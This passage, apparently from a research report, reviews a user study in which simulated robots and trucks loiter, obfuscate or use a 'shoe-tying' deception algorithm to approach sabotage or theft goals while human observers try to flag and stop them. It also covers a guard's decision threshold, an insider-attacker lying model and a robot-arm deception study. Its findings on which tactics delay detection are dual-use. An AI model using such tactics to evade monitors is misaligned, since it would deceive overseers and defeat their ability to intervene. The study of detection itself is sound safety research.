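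To generate loitering, the program sent the agent along an optimal route to the edge of the radius, added a fixed number of random moves and then let it finish. For obfuscation, it kept adjusting the plan to maintain the balance of probabilities. For deception, it used a *shoe-tying algorithm*, named after the film detective who stops to tie a shoelace while following someone. The agent goes halfway to the dangerous goal, makes a purposeful detour to a random place, and repeats this until it is within the radius. As printed, the algorithm checks the distance only after a detour, so the loop ends only when a random detour finishes within the radius.

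### What the participants saw and did

Thirty people each watched 15 videos, five in each of three settings. In a warehouse, robots could push boxes into storage or steal them through a doorway. In a hospital, robots could go to one of three charging points or sabotage one of two MRI scanners. In a delivery network, trucks and planes carried three chemicals that would be dangerous if they all arrived at the same place. Participants knew that the robots or drivers might be aware of being watched, and that some robots might have been tampered with.

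In each setting, participants saw the three suspicious behaviours, as well as an optimal plan for a dangerous goal and one for a safe goal. They could press "Suspicious" to alert security and then "Stop" to halt the agent, or press "Safe", which ended the video. The table gives results from 430 valid viewings, with averages in the last three columns.

| Behaviour | Pressed "Suspicious" | Pressed "Stop" | Steps before "Suspicious" | Distance from nearest dangerous goal at that point | Actions from "Suspicious" to "Stop" |
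|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, safe goal | 23% | 13% | 13.6 | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| Direct, dangerous goal | 92% | 81% | 16.2 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| Obfuscation | 85% | 74% | 23.9 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Loitering | 87% | 82% | 22.3 | 14.6 | 8.2 |
| Deception | 88% | 79% | 30.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 |

Masters and colleagues write in their abstract that people found the generated plans significantly more suspicious than the baselines. People did find them more suspicious than the direct route to a safe goal, but they flagged the direct route to a dangerous goal slightly more often than any of the three generated behaviours. The rates of "Suspicious" and "Stop" responses were each about seven percentage points lower for obfuscation than for the direct route to a dangerous goal. That gap is small for roughly 86 viewings of each behaviour, and Masters and colleagues report no separate test of it.

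People flagged the obfuscating agent about eight steps later than the direct one, when it was about three steps closer to a dangerous goal. In a combined test, obfuscating and deceptive agents got significantly closer before people flagged them. This partly supports measures such as the last deceptive point, which reward an agent for getting close before the observer is sure. But about three-quarters of people still stopped the obfuscating agent.

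Masters and colleagues call loitering the most suspicious behaviour because people waited longest between flagging the agent and stopping it. The wait may instead mean that people were less sure the agent was dangerous, since they flagged loitering about as often as the other behaviours.

### When ambiguity attracts attention

The experiment can't show whether ambiguity by itself makes people suspicious, because every obfuscating agent was heading for a dangerous goal. A fair test would include an agent that takes an equally ambiguous route to a safe goal. Four of the five behaviours also ended in danger, which may have taught participants to distrust nearly any behaviour they saw.

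An ambiguous agent may still run into trouble, because a guard can act without knowing its goal. The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose that stopping a harmless robot does 1 unit of harm, letting a scanner be damaged does 10, and the guard has to decide now. If the robot is heading for a scanner with probability *p*, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from stopping it and 10*p* from letting it continue, so she should stop it whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the robot kept all five hospital destinations equally likely, *p* would be 40%, so she should stop it even though its plan would be 5-ambiguous, the most that five goals allow.

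The same calculation applies to a harmless robot that obfuscates only to protect a patient's privacy. Even direct behaviour can raise false alarms when people find the domain hard to follow. Participants were much more likely to flag a direct route to a safe goal in the delivery network than in the hospital or warehouse.

An agent that needs to avoid suspicion might do better by making one innocent goal look likely than by keeping many goals possible. *Mental Model-based Generation of Lies for Insider Threat Modeling* (Cates and Sreedharan, 2026) describes an attacker inside an organisation who does this. The attacker appears to work on an assigned task while getting close enough to a covert goal to switch to it, and can lie to explain away anything odd.

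If people notice the deception, they may trust the agent less afterwards. Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab a bottle before a robot arm reached it. After two honest practice rounds, the arm exaggerated its motion towards the wrong bottle. Seven people thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, three assumed the arm had to move that way and two credited a programmer. On average, people rated the robot a better opponent afterwards but trusted it significantly less. One man who thought the deception was deliberate trusted the robot as much as before, because it hadn't broken any rules.
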